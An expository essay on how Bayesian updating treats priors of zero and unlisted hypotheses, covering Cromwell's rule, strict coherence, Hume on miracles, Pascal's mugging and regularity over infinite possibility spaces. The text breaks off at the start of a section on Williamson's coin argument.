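# Zero priors and unknown alternatives in Bayesian updating

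## What does Bayesian updating do to a prior of zero?

Bayesian updating revises probabilities as evidence comes in. The probabilities measure someone's confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Evidence can change a probability between those two values, but a claim that starts at exactly 0 or exactly 1 stays there, however much evidence arrives. An explanation that nobody included at the start can't gain probability either, and the omission is much harder to notice than a prior of 0.

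### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Suppose a car will not start. The driver can think of three explanations (a flat battery, an empty tank or a broken starter motor) and gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, based on past trouble with the car. These are the *priors*, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the driver considers the next piece of evidence.

The driver then switches on the headlights, and they shine at full strength. This is unlikely if the battery is flat, say 5%, but likely if the tank is empty or the starter motor is broken, say 90% in either case. These figures are the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence if each hypothesis is true. The driver wants to know the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

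People often mix up likelihoods and posteriors. A 90% chance of bright headlights if the tank is empty does not mean a 90% chance that the tank is empty if the headlights are bright. *Bayes Rule*, a chapter of the statistician Dennis Lindley's book *Understanding Uncertainty*, has a name for such pairs, "transposed conditionals", and opens with a warning about how often people confuse them. Bayes' theorem is the formula that leads from one to the other. For a list of hypotheses H₁, H₂, … Hₙ, of which exactly one is true, and evidence E:

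P(H₁ given E) = P(E given H₁) × P(H₁) / P(E)

where

P(E) = P(E given H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E given H₂) × P(H₂) + … + P(E given Hₙ) × P(Hₙ)

The numerator multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by its prior. For the car, this gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the battery, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the tank and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the starter motor. The denominator is the sum of these products for every hypothesis on the list, 0.39, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1. The battery's probability falls from 60% to about 8%, while the tank's rises from 30% to about 69% and the starter motor's from 10% to about 23%.

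Every posterior depends on the whole list of hypotheses, because each one contributes to the denominator of Bayes' rule. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, describe updating as a competition in prediction, in which hypotheses that predicted the data relatively well gain plausibility at the expense of those that predicted it badly. On this view, learning needs at least two rival hypotheses. A person with only one, they write, has "an unshakable conviction", which no observation can change.

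As Lindley (2000) writes in *The philosophy of statistics*, "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior," so when more evidence arrives, the driver repeats the procedure starting from 8%, 69% and 23%.

There is a shorter version for comparing two hypotheses. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels the denominator, which leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other. The prior odds of tank to battery were 30 to 60, or 1 to 2. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor, 0.9/0.05 = 18, gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, which matches 69% against 8% after rounding.

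The same formula works for a hypothesis H against its denial, not-H, but it still depends on the other explanations after the cancellation. The likelihood of the evidence under "not the battery" is an average over all of them, weighted by their priors, so computing it requires some view of what they are.

### Why zero stays zero

The proof needs only the definition of a conditional probability, P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), and the fact that "H and E" can never be more probable than H alone.

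- If P(H) = 0, then P(H and E) = 0, so P(H given E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.
- If P(H) = 1, then P(not-H) = 0, which by the line above stays at 0, so P(H given E) = 1.

Both lines assume that P(E) is above zero, since otherwise the division is undefined. Textbooks include this condition in the rule itself, as *Further Constraints on Rational Belief*, a chapter on how beliefs should respond to new information, does. Suppose a driver is certain that the battery is flat and that a flat battery makes bright headlights impossible, and then the headlights come on bright. The likelihood is now 0 instead of 0.05, and multiplying it by the prior of 1 gives a denominator of zero. The formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so updating cannot correct the driver's belief.

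### One in a million is not nearly zero

A prior of one in a million is close to zero, but evidence can raise it, whereas a prior of zero stays at zero. Suppose twenty tests each give a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the results are independent of each other once we fix whether the hypothesis is true, their Bayes factors multiply to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Prior odds of 1 to 999,999 then become posterior odds of about 1.05 to 1.

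| Number of 2-to-1 tests | Probability, starting from one in a million | Log-odds (base 2) | Probability, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | −19.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −9.9 | 0 |
| 15 | 3.2% | −4.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 51% | +0.1 | 0 |
| 25 | 97% | +5.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 99.9% | +10.1 | 0 |

Over the first ten tests the tiny probability hardly seems to change, and an onlooker might think that the person who started with it was as stubborn as the person who started with zero. After ten more tests it has risen to about one half. Starting from one in a trillion would only double the number of tests needed, to about forty. The tests must be independent, though, so twenty readings from one faulty instrument would not count as twenty tests.

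The third column shows why the two cases differ so much. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so each 2-to-1 test moves the hypothesis up by exactly one step, wherever it starts. Even odds are at 0 on this scale and one in a million is at about −20. A probability of zero means odds of 0 to 1, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and a probability of one is at plus infinity. No finite number of finite steps leads back from either. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* also makes the converse point that someone who starts at an ordinary probability would need infinitely strong evidence to reach 0 or 1.

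One apparent exception is seeing a coin land tails, which can reduce the probability of the hypothesis "this coin has two heads" to zero. This happens only if the observer already gave zero probability to misreading the coin, which makes the likelihood of seeing a tail under that hypothesis exactly 0. An observer who allows for a misreading gets a very small posterior instead.

Cook, a blogger on statistics, illustrates the difference between "a skeptical mind and a closed mind" with an example from the statistician Jim Berger. A musician who claims to be able to tell Haydn from Mozart identifies ten excerpts out of ten. A drunk who claims to be able to predict coin tosses also gets ten out of ten. Pure guessing would do this once in 1,024 tries, so the Bayes factor for perfect ability against guessing is 1,024 in both cases. Someone who thought the musician's claim as likely as not should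 now be almost sure of it. Someone who gave the drunk's claim a probability of one in a million should now give it about one in a thousand. Someone who gave it a probability of zero should still give it zero, however many more tosses the drunk predicts.

### Cromwell's rule

The advice to avoid probabilities of zero and one is known as Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell. In the summer of 1650 he was leading an English army into Scotland, where the Church supported the future Charles II, whose father the English had executed the year before. On 3 August he wrote to the Church's General Assembly from his camp at Musselburgh, outside Edinburgh, and a London printer published the text that year as *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*. The letter shows few signs that Cromwell doubted himself, but in it he asked the ministers whether everything they said was "infallibly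 agreeable to the Word of God" and begged them "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken". (Writers of the time placed compassion in the bowels.)

Lindley connected Cromwell's name with probability in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), a paper for a symposium in Lisbon. After showing that no evidence can move a probability of zero, Lindley remarks that the usual Bayesian rules allow such a probability, but that it seems "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence". Lindley therefore proposes a further requirement, which "might be called Cromwell's rule", that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, no value should have a probability of zero. For a continuous quantity, such as a length, the probability density should be zero nowhere. Whether anything like this is possible for every conceivable proposition at once is a harder mathematical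 question.

Popular versions often shorten the rule to "never use 0 or 1", but Lindley made an exception for logic. Most people should give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of π being 7, but a careful calculation can settle the matter, and the resulting 0 or 1 does not break the rule. The 2000 paper includes the exception in its definition, which allows a probability of 1 for A, given B, only if A follows logically from B. *Cromwell's Law*, a page on the Understanding Uncertainty site from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, cites page 91 of Lindley's *Understanding Uncertainty* for the same version, covering both 0 and 1.

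A well-known example comes from Lindley's textbook *Making decisions* (1985), as quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's rule*. A decision-maker who thinks something cannot be true, and so gives it a probability of zero, will never respond to any data, which Lindley thinks "surely absurd". He advises, "So leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". One in a million is enough, but with a probability of zero, the decision-maker would remain unmoved even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

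Lindley's argument is about what happens when evidence arrives later. It gives no reason to take green cheese seriously now, and assigning it a probability of one in a million is far from taking it seriously. Philosophers disagree about whether his advice is sound for telepathy or alien probes, and about whether a prior of zero is dogmatic or sensible in those cases.

### Impossible, unlisted and unthought-of

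People rarely assign a prior of zero on purpose, but the 1980 paper gives a good example of how they can do it without noticing. A scientist models a long string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist's probability for a one on the next toss is still exactly ½, because the model gave every other possible bias of the coin a prior of zero.

If the scientist allows for any bias, a hundred zeros will lead to a confident forecast of another zero. But if the string alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the forecast for the next symbol is about ½ because half the symbols are ones, even though the pattern is obvious. A richer model, in which each symbol may depend on the one before, can predict alternation but can't fully predict 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where a one follows a one half the time. Each model gives zero prior to something that the next one includes. Lindley's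 practical answer is to work with a simple model, give it a probability near one but not exactly one, and drop it when the data don't seem to fit it.

The scientist probably did not think a biased coin was impossible. Three different states of mind lead to the same arithmetic, and the car example shows how they differ. Many modern cars have an immobiliser, an anti-theft device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key.

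One driver may have considered the hypothesis that the immobiliser is at fault, *judged it impossible*, and given it a probability of 0. There is nothing wrong with that if the reason is logical. If the reason is only that the device has never failed before, Cromwell's rule applies, and the remedy is a small positive probability.

Another driver knows about immobilisers but leaves the hypothesis off the list to keep things simple. The three priors of 60%, 30% and 10% already add up to 1, so the calculation proceeds as if the omitted explanation had a prior of zero. Lindley shows that if the omitted possibilities have a small total probability, leaving them out changes any other probability by less than twice that amount, so the omission can be harmless as long as they stay improbable.

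Suppose 2% would have been a fair prior for a faulty immobiliser, with the other three explanations scaled down to make room. The bright headlights, which are 90% likely with a faulty immobiliser too, raise its probability to about 4.5%. The driver then notices a blinking padlock symbol on the dashboard, which has a 90% chance of appearing if the immobiliser is to blame and a 1% chance otherwise. This raises the immobiliser's probability to 81%. If the immobiliser was never on the list, the symbol is equally unlikely under all three explanations, so the empty tank stays at 69% and the driver goes to buy petrol. The driver can correct this by going back, adding the immobiliser with a reasonable prior, and updating on the same evidence again.

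A driver who has *never thought of* the immobiliser is in a worse position, because there is no judgement to correct or shortcut to undo. This driver has not assigned the hypothesis any probability, but leaving it out of the calculation has the same effect as assigning it zero. Anyone who reads Lindley's sentence about green cheese has thought of that hypothesis and can leave a little probability for it, but this driver cannot do the same for the immobiliser. A mechanic could supply the missing idea, but for some questions in science nobody can, because the right answer is an *unconceived alternative*, a serious explanation that nobody has yet formulated.

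Bayes' theorem also does not cover the moment when someone first thinks of a hypothesis. It describes learning that something is true, whereas *awareness growth* means considering a hypothesis for the first time. Lindley gave an example in 1980. A person works out in advance how confident to be about something if it rains tomorrow, then stands in the rain and realizes that the calculation ignored wet clothes. Lindley allows the person to depart from the earlier figure, because the original set of quantities was too small, but gives no formula for the new one. The obvious precaution is to reserve some probability beforehand for "something else", which raises the question of how probable any evidence is if something else is true.

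## Is it dogmatic to give an extraordinary hypothesis a prior of zero?

An extraordinary hypothesis is one that background knowledge makes very improbable, such as telepathy. Suppose a psychologist who has read about decades of unconvincing experiments puts the probability of telepathy at exactly zero. Critics who call this prior dogmatic may mean that no evidence would ever change her mind, that she is surer than her evidence allows, or that she would refuse to rethink her assumptions when they stopped working. Any one of these could be true of her without the others.

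Someone who gives a hypothesis a prior of zero is immune to evidence for it, as long as she learns only by *conditioning*, which means adopting the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. The physicist Ariel Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) illustrate this with a person who is certain that Jupiter has no moons. This person may not bother to look through a telescope, or may look, see little bright spots and dismiss them as optical illusions.

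Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, but some other ways of learning can. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like market prices, with a share in a statement paying 1 if the statement is true. The procedure can price an open statement at zero for a while, which breaks Cromwell's rule. But if the price sank towards zero permanently, a trader could spend half its money on one share, half of the remainder on a second, cheaper share, and so on, buying any number of shares with a fixed amount of money. The procedure's definition excludes prices that traders can exploit in this way, so in the long run the price of a statement that nobody can refute stays above some positive number.

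The psychologist is also overconfident. Each failed experiment makes telepathy less probable by some finite factor, so no number of failures can justify a probability of exactly zero. How much this overconfidence matters depends on how we measure error. The Brier score, which forecasters often use, squares the gap between the probability and the truth. If telepathy turns out to be real, a forecast of zero scores 1 (the worst possible) and a forecast of one in a million scores 0.999998, which is hardly better. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever turned out to be true, with higher scores being worse. In base 2, the one-in-a-million forecast scores about 20 and the psychologist's forecast scores infinity.

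A prior of zero doesn't by itself show whether someone would refuse to rethink her assumptions. She may have used zero as shorthand for "not worth including" and be ready to change it after a good experiment.

### Bets that can be lost but never won

In 1955 the philosopher Abner Shimony and the mathematician John Kemeny published an argument against zero priors that does not depend on any evidence arriving later. It extends an older argument about *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee one side a loss whatever happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone who bets at odds that violate the basic axioms of probability is exposed to one. The psychologist's odds satisfy the axioms, so she is safe from a guaranteed loss. Shimony's complaint was that she is still open to something nearly as bad:

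1. A ticket pays £1,000 if telepathy exists and nothing otherwise. Its fair price is the prize multiplied by the probability, which for her is £1,000 × 0 = £0.
2. At a fair price she should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. She should therefore be willing to give it away.
3. If telepathy does not exist, she ends up where she started. If it does exist, she owes £1,000.
4. She can't come out ahead in either case, yet the bet looks fair to her, because 0 × (−£1,000) + 1 × £0 = £0. It would look just as fair if the prize were everything she owns.

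A colleague who gives telepathy a probability of one in a million would charge a tenth of a penny for a ticket that pays £1,000 if telepathy exists. The colleague keeps the tenth of a penny if telepathy does not exist and loses nearly £1,000 if it does.

Philosophers now call the requirement she violates *strict coherence*. According to Ian Hacking's *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony had called it "coherence" and Kemeny "strict fairness". Tommaso Flaminio's *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* explains that a bookmaker's prices are strictly coherent if every possibility of loss comes with a possibility of gain.

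Kemeny proved the converse in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, that someone who gives every possible outcome a positive probability won't accept a set of fair bets that can lose but can't win. The proof for finitely many outcomes uses the fact that a set of fair bets has an expected gain of zero, so the gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, add up to zero. If all the probabilities are positive and one outcome brings a loss, some other outcome must bring a gain to balance it. A loss can occur without a possible gain only if the losing outcome has a probability of zero and so drops out of the sum.

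The argument has weak points. The psychologist can refuse to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes about Dutch books in general, even if she thinks the bet is fair. She will also say that she will never have to pay the loss. But she agrees that telepathy is logically possible, so it is odd for her to see no difference between keeping a ticket that might pay £1,000 and giving it away.

In *Regularity Reformulated*, the philosopher Weng Hong Tang found a gap in Shimony's argument, which works only if the person can be certain of a claim and wrong about it at the same time. That is impossible for "I exist", since nobody can lose a bet on their own existence, even though their existence is not logically necessary. Tang's repaired rule allows a probability of 1 only when reasoning alone shows that nobody in that position could be certain and mistaken. Certainty about one's own existence may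 pass this test, but certainty that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE fails it, as does the psychologist's certainty about telepathy.

So the repaired argument still counts against her, but it requires only a positive prior, however small, and it requires this for telepathy and green cheese alike.

### Lewis, Savage and Yudkowsky

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis made regularity part of the definition of a reasonable initial probability function. Such a function gives zero only to the "empty proposition", which is true in no possible world. One reason was convenience. Conditioning on a claim means dividing by its probability, and Lewis wanted this to be defined for every claim that could be true. The other reason was to avoid dogmatism. Lewis wrote that someone who initially gave zero to any other proposition and learned by conditioning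 "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Lewis knew that there may be too many possible worlds for ordinary numbers to give every possible proposition a positive probability, and proposed using infinitely small numbers, which mathematicians and philosophers still dispute.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage gave psychologists more practical advice in a 1963 paper introducing Bayesian statistics, telling them to keep the mind at least ajar. Part of the appeal of Bayesian methods was that people who start with different opinions should come to agree as they share more evidence. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* points out that Savage's original convergence result covers only investigators with "non-extreme views" over the same finite list of hypotheses. Bayesians use this result to answer the charge that priors are arbitrary,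 but it doesn't cover someone who gives a hypothesis a prior of zero.

In the 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, made the more radical proposal that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer, though people sometimes use it as one. The argument rests on the logarithmic scale of odds described earlier, on which 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every number between them. Yudkowsky measures distances on this scale in decibels, with ten decibels meaning a factor of ten in the odds. The probabilities 0.502 and 0.503 are about 0.02 decibels apart, while 0.9999 and 0.99999 are ten apart, even though the second pair looks much closer on the usual scale.

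The scale shows that nobody can reach certainty through finite evidence, but not whether anyone may start there. A change of scale can't settle that question because, as Yudkowsky notes, a probability of 0 is just odds of 0 on the plain odds scale. Yudkowsky also accepts that the proposal would require mathematicians to rederive the theorems that depend on a complete list of cases whose probabilities add up to 1. Even the usual list of six faces for a die is incomplete, Yudkowsky says, because the die might land on its edge or a meteor might strike it.

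### Did Hume give miracles a prior of zero?

The dispute is much older than Cromwell's rule. In "Of Miracles", a chapter of the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that the wise proportion their belief to the evidence. He held that a miracle violates a law of nature, and that "firm and unalterable experience" has established those laws. He concluded that this experience is a "proof" against any miracle, and that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

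If "proof" means a probability of 1 for the law, the miracle has a probability of zero and no testimony can raise it. Richard Price, the minister who had sent Thomas Bayes's essay on probability to the Royal Society after Bayes's death, objected in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that even the most uniform experience does not show that an event will always happen. Price had already discussed, in an appendix to Bayes's essay, someone who sees the sun rise for the first time and gradually comes to expect it.

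A modern version of the calculation supports Price. Let every possible value of the chance of a sunrise be equally probable at the outset. After a million sunrises without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is 1 in 1,000,002, which is small but not zero. The probability that the *next million* will all happen is only about one half. (The same assumption has an awkward side, because it gives zero probability to the chance being exactly 1, so a law with no exceptions could never gain support.)

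Price also pointed out that people rightly believe reports of very improbable things. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong winner of a million-ticket lottery one time in a hundred. If it reports that ticket 413,207 won, a reader should be 99% confident that this ticket won, although the probability beforehand was one in a million. Hume wrote to Price that the argument was new, plausible and ingenious, "and perhaps solid".

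The lottery example supports belief in miracles less than it seems to. A newspaper that makes a mistake could print any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to print 413,207 by mistake. If its mistakes always produced 413,207, the reader's confidence that this number won should be only about one in ten thousand. A false report of a miracle may be closer to this case, since people have reasons to tell that particular story.

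John Earman, a philosopher of science, took Price's side in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). On Earman's reconstruction, Hume relies on a crude rule of induction: if every A so far has been a B, the probability that the next A is a B is 1. Scientists don't reason like that. When Earman was writing, nobody had seen a proton decay, but physicists kept looking rather than conclude that decay was impossible. Earman also considers a more modest reading of Hume's line about testimony, on which a miracle is credible only if, given the testimony, it is more probable than not. On that reading Hume was right, but trivially so. Earman also uses an argument from the mathematician Charles Babbage that enough independent witnesses can overcome any positive prior, however small, provided that each is somewhat more likely to report a miracle that happened than one that did not. The argument fails if the prior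 is zero, so whether it answers Hume depends on whether he meant a zero prior or a very small one.

Robert Fogelin replied in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003) that Hume never claimed that testimony could not establish a miracle. On this reading, Hume sets the standard that testimony must meet in the first half of the chapter, and argues in the second half that testimony for religious miracles has never come close to it. The text supports Fogelin well. Hume imagines that writers in every language agree that darkness covered the whole Earth for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers bring back the same tradition from everywhere. He says philosophers should then accept the event and look for its causes. Hume also allows that a superior proof can overturn another proof, which could not happen if a proof meant a probability of 1.

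Another of Hume's examples suggests that he did not give miracles a prior of zero. He says that if all the historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years, he would not have the least inclination to believe it. But his reason is that human "knavery and folly" are so common that they are the more likely explanation, and someone with a zero prior would not need to make that comparison.

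Fogelin's reading, that Hume gives miracles a tiny prior rather than a zero prior, therefore seems better. Price and Earman are still right that a probability of zero can't come from experience. Someone who starts from a regular probability function like Lewis's and conditions on every recorded death will give a resurrection some positive probability, because the record is logically compatible with a single exception.

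### Zeros that Bayesians accept

Defenders of zero priors can point out that Bayesian updating also produces zeros. After the driver in the earlier example conditions on the headlights being bright, the driver assigns a probability of 1 to "the headlights are bright" and 0 to "the headlights are dim". If the driver later suspects a trick of the light, conditioning cannot change these probabilities. Lewis's requirement allows this because it applies only to someone's initial probability function.

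The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. The driver works out the probability of a flat battery for each possible state of the headlights, then averages these probabilities, weighted by how likely each state now seems. Suppose sunlight on the car leaves the driver only 95% sure that the headlights are bright. The probability of a flat battery is about 8% if they are bright and 93% if they are dim, so Jeffrey's rule gives 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 93%, or about 12%. The driver can revise the 95% after looking again.

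Jeffrey's rule lets the driver update without being certain of the evidence, but it can't raise a prior of zero, because the updated probability is an average of zeros. The comparison with evidence also supports the psychologist's prior of zero less than it might seem to, because the driver ruled out dim headlights by looking at them, whereas nothing the psychologist has observed contradicts the existence of telepathy.

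She has a better defence in statistical practice. A physicist who analyses readings from a detector does not include a term for the possibility that staff influence the readings with their minds, which amounts to giving that possibility a probability of zero. This is a simplification, and whether it is dogmatic depends on what the physicist does when the readings look wrong.

In a 1980 paper, the statistician George Box described science as alternating between two activities. Researchers assume a model and use Bayes' theorem to estimate the quantities in it, then criticize the model by comparing the data with what the model predicts. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a similar view in 2013, in which the criticism takes place outside Bayesian updating. Lindley's scientist, for example, models a string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. If the string alternates perfectly for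 100 symbols, conditioning within the model will never reveal the pattern. But the scientist can count how often the symbol changes. Under the model, the expected count is about 50 out of 99, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual count is 99, about ten standard deviations higher, which is a good reason to replace the model.

Models without zero priors need such checks too. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of an estimate one standard error above zero, which noise could easily produce. Even with a flat prior, which excludes no value, the posterior probability that the true value is positive is 84%. That means offering odds of about 5 to 1 on almost no evidence, which is unreasonable.

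One objection is that a prior can't be tested. A critic of Bayesian methods argues this in *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors* (2015), an exchange on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog. The critic says that one can check a frequentist's assumptions with enough data, but that the unknown quantity has only one true value, which reveals little about the distribution it supposedly came from. This is a reasonable worry about the exact shape of a prior, but it applies less to a prior of zero. If the truth lies in the excluded region, and the excluded hypotheses predict noticeably different data, the mismatch between the data and the remaining hypotheses will grow as data accumulate.

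A harder problem is that the scientist has to think of counting the changes. Every string of 100 symbols is equally improbable for a fair coin, so improbability alone is no reason to reject the model. The scientist has to choose which feature of the data to examine, and one who doesn't suspect telepathy may never choose the feature that would reveal it.

The defence also works only if the scientist regards the zero as an assumption. If the psychologist really believes that telepathy has no chance of being true, she has no reason to run the check. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) treats Cromwell's rule as a formal version of scientific fallibilism, the view that any empirical belief might be mistaken. A fallibilist can still put zeros in a model, as long as the zeros don't represent her beliefs.

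### A prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰

Suppose the psychologist raises her prior from zero to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. She now meets the requirement set by Lindley, Lewis and Shimony, but is she more open-minded?

In principle, evidence could persuade someone who gives telepathy prior odds of 1 to 10^100. A hundred independent results, each ten times as likely if telepathy exists, would bring her to even odds. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) observe in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* that a hypothesis with a very low prior needs a "tremendous amount" of new evidence, or evidence that makes the other possibilities highly improbable. In practice she may never get it, because the results would stop being independent long before the hundredth. A single fault, such as a forged archive or a delusion of her own, could always lie behind everything she has seen.

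Suppose that chance is one in a billion, which is generous to the evidence, and that such a fault would produce exactly what she has observed. The evidence then has a likelihood of at least one in a billion even if telepathy does not exist. Its likelihood if telepathy exists can't be more than 1, so the Bayes factor can't exceed a billion, however many results she collects.

| Prior | Independent 10-to-1 results needed for even odds | Best possible odds if a single fault has a one-in-a-billion chance |
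|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 1,000 to 1 in favour |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 10⁹¹ to 1 against |
| 0 | no number is enough | no change |

The rows for 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0 describe people who would behave identically for the rest of their lives. The difference between their priors would matter only if they could completely rule out every alternative, including the single fault. Bayes' rule would then raise the prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, but it would be undefined for the prior of zero because it would require dividing zero by zero.

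Limits like this come from the structure of the evidence, and a textbook calculation that multiplies one Bayes factor after another can hide them. *The Spirit of Cromwell's Rule* explores cases in which such simplified representations fail at the extremes, and limits on how far successive pieces of evidence should change someone's mind. Asking someone to describe evidence that she might actually meet and that would bring her to even odds is a better test of her open-mindedness than checking that her prior is positive. Someone with a prior of one in a million can pass this test. With a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the psychologist follows Cromwell's rule but is about as hard to persuade as before.

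A positive prior can also lead to bad decisions if the hypothesis comes with enormous stakes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to give him a vast number of extra days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance that this is true and the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days, the expected gain is 100 days, which is worth more than a wallet. However small a positive probability Pascal assigns, the mugger can promise enough days to outweigh it. A positive prior can therefore lead Pascal to pay for a promise that is almost certainly false, much as a zero prior would lead him to give away tickets for nothing in the argument for strict coherence. A prior of zero would protect Pascal from the mugger, but so would a limit on how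 much any outcome can be worth, or a prior that shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow. Either of the last two would let him keep his wallet and still change his mind if the mugger started performing miracles.

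## Can every possibility be given a prior above zero?

Regularity is easy to satisfy when there are only a few hypotheses, as with the car that won't start, because the driver only has to avoid giving any of them a prior of zero. With infinitely many possibilities, the arithmetic can force some priors to be zero. If everyone has to give a prior of zero to something, the psychologist's zero prior for telepathy may look less dogmatic.

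### A point on a dial

Suppose a spinning needle can stop at any exact position on a circular dial. At most two positions can have a probability of 1/2 or more, since three would add up to at least 1.5. In general, at most *n* mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/*n* or more, because *n* + 1 of them would add up to more than 1.

Every positive number is at least 1/*n* for some whole number *n*. We can therefore list the positions with positive probability by starting with any that have a probability of 1, then adding those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds finitely many positions, so every position with positive probability has a definite place on the list. Mathematicians call a collection *countable* if a list like this, which may be endless, can include all its members.

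The positions on the dial are not countable. Each position can be written as a decimal fraction of a full turn, so that 0.25 is a quarter of the way round. Given any list of positions, we can construct a decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 avoids trouble with decimals like 0.4999…, which equals 0.5.) This decimal is a position on the dial that is not on the list. So the list of positions with a positive probability always leaves some out, in fact uncountably many. Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) proves this for any uncountable collection of exclusive possibilities, without assuming that the dial is fair.

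In practice, people assign probabilities to ranges of positions. On a fair dial, the needle has a 1/4 chance of stopping in the top quarter and a one-in-a-million chance of stopping in a given millionth of the circle. Each exact position has a probability of zero, yet the needle will stop at one of them, so a probability of zero does not mean impossible here. Lindley's version of Cromwell's rule for continuous quantities allows for this by requiring only that the density be above zero everywhere.

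These zeros also create a problem for updating. Suppose someone learns that the needle stopped at exactly 3 o'clock or exactly 9 o'clock. The probability of 3 o'clock should now be 1/2, but the usual formula gives 0 divided by 0. Hájek concludes that we should treat conditional probability as the basic notion instead of defining it as a ratio. If we do, the probability of 3 o'clock can rise from 0 to 1/2. This doesn't contradict the proof that a zero prior stays zero, because that proof applies only when the evidence has a positive probability.

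### An endless list

A countable list of hypotheses is less troublesome. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every positive whole number. We can give the tickets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in order. These probabilities are all above zero and add up to 1, but they are far from equal.

No ordinary probabilities can make a lottery with countably infinitely many tickets fair. If each ticket had a one-in-a-million chance, the first million and one tickets would add up to more than 1. If each ticket had a chance of zero, the total would be zero instead of 1 under the standard axioms. These include *countable additivity*, which says that the probability that one of a countable list of exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

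We can choose how quickly the probabilities shrink. If we halve them each time, ticket 20 has a probability of about one in a million. Giving ticket *n* a probability of 1/(*n* × (*n* + 1)) also adds up to 1, but the probability doesn't fall to about one in a million until ticket 1,000. However we assign the probabilities, at most a million tickets can have a probability of at least one in a million, and infinitely many must have less. If the tickets are scientific hypotheses, someone has to decide which ones get the higher probabilities.

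### Smaller than any fraction

Some philosophers have tried to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. An *infinitesimal* is a number that is greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other fraction 1/*n*. No ordinary number is infinitesimal, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitesimals while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. For example, if ε is an infinitesimal, 2ε is also an infinitesimal and is twice as large. The numbers in such an extended system are called *hyperreals*.

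The counting proof does not rule out giving every position on the dial a probability of ε, because ε is smaller than 1/*n* for every *n*. Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms both suggested this in 1980. The mathematicians Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg had already shown that every point on a line of length 1 can have the same infinitesimal probability, while the probability of each ordinary stretch differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal. These probabilities are not countably additive, because the usual definition of an infinite sum does not carry over to hyperreals.

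Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, defend a theory that replaces countable additivity with another kind of infinite sum. In their fair lottery, each ticket has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number measuring how many tickets there are, so a ticket is worth slightly more than nothing to its owner. On their measure, a collection is always larger than any part of it, unlike in Cantor's theory, where there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. If we learn that ticket 1, 2 or 3 won, the probability that it was ticket 1 is 1/α divided by 3/α, or 1/3. With ordinary zeros, this would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

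### Williamson's coin

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals can't save regularity either. The argument has four steps:

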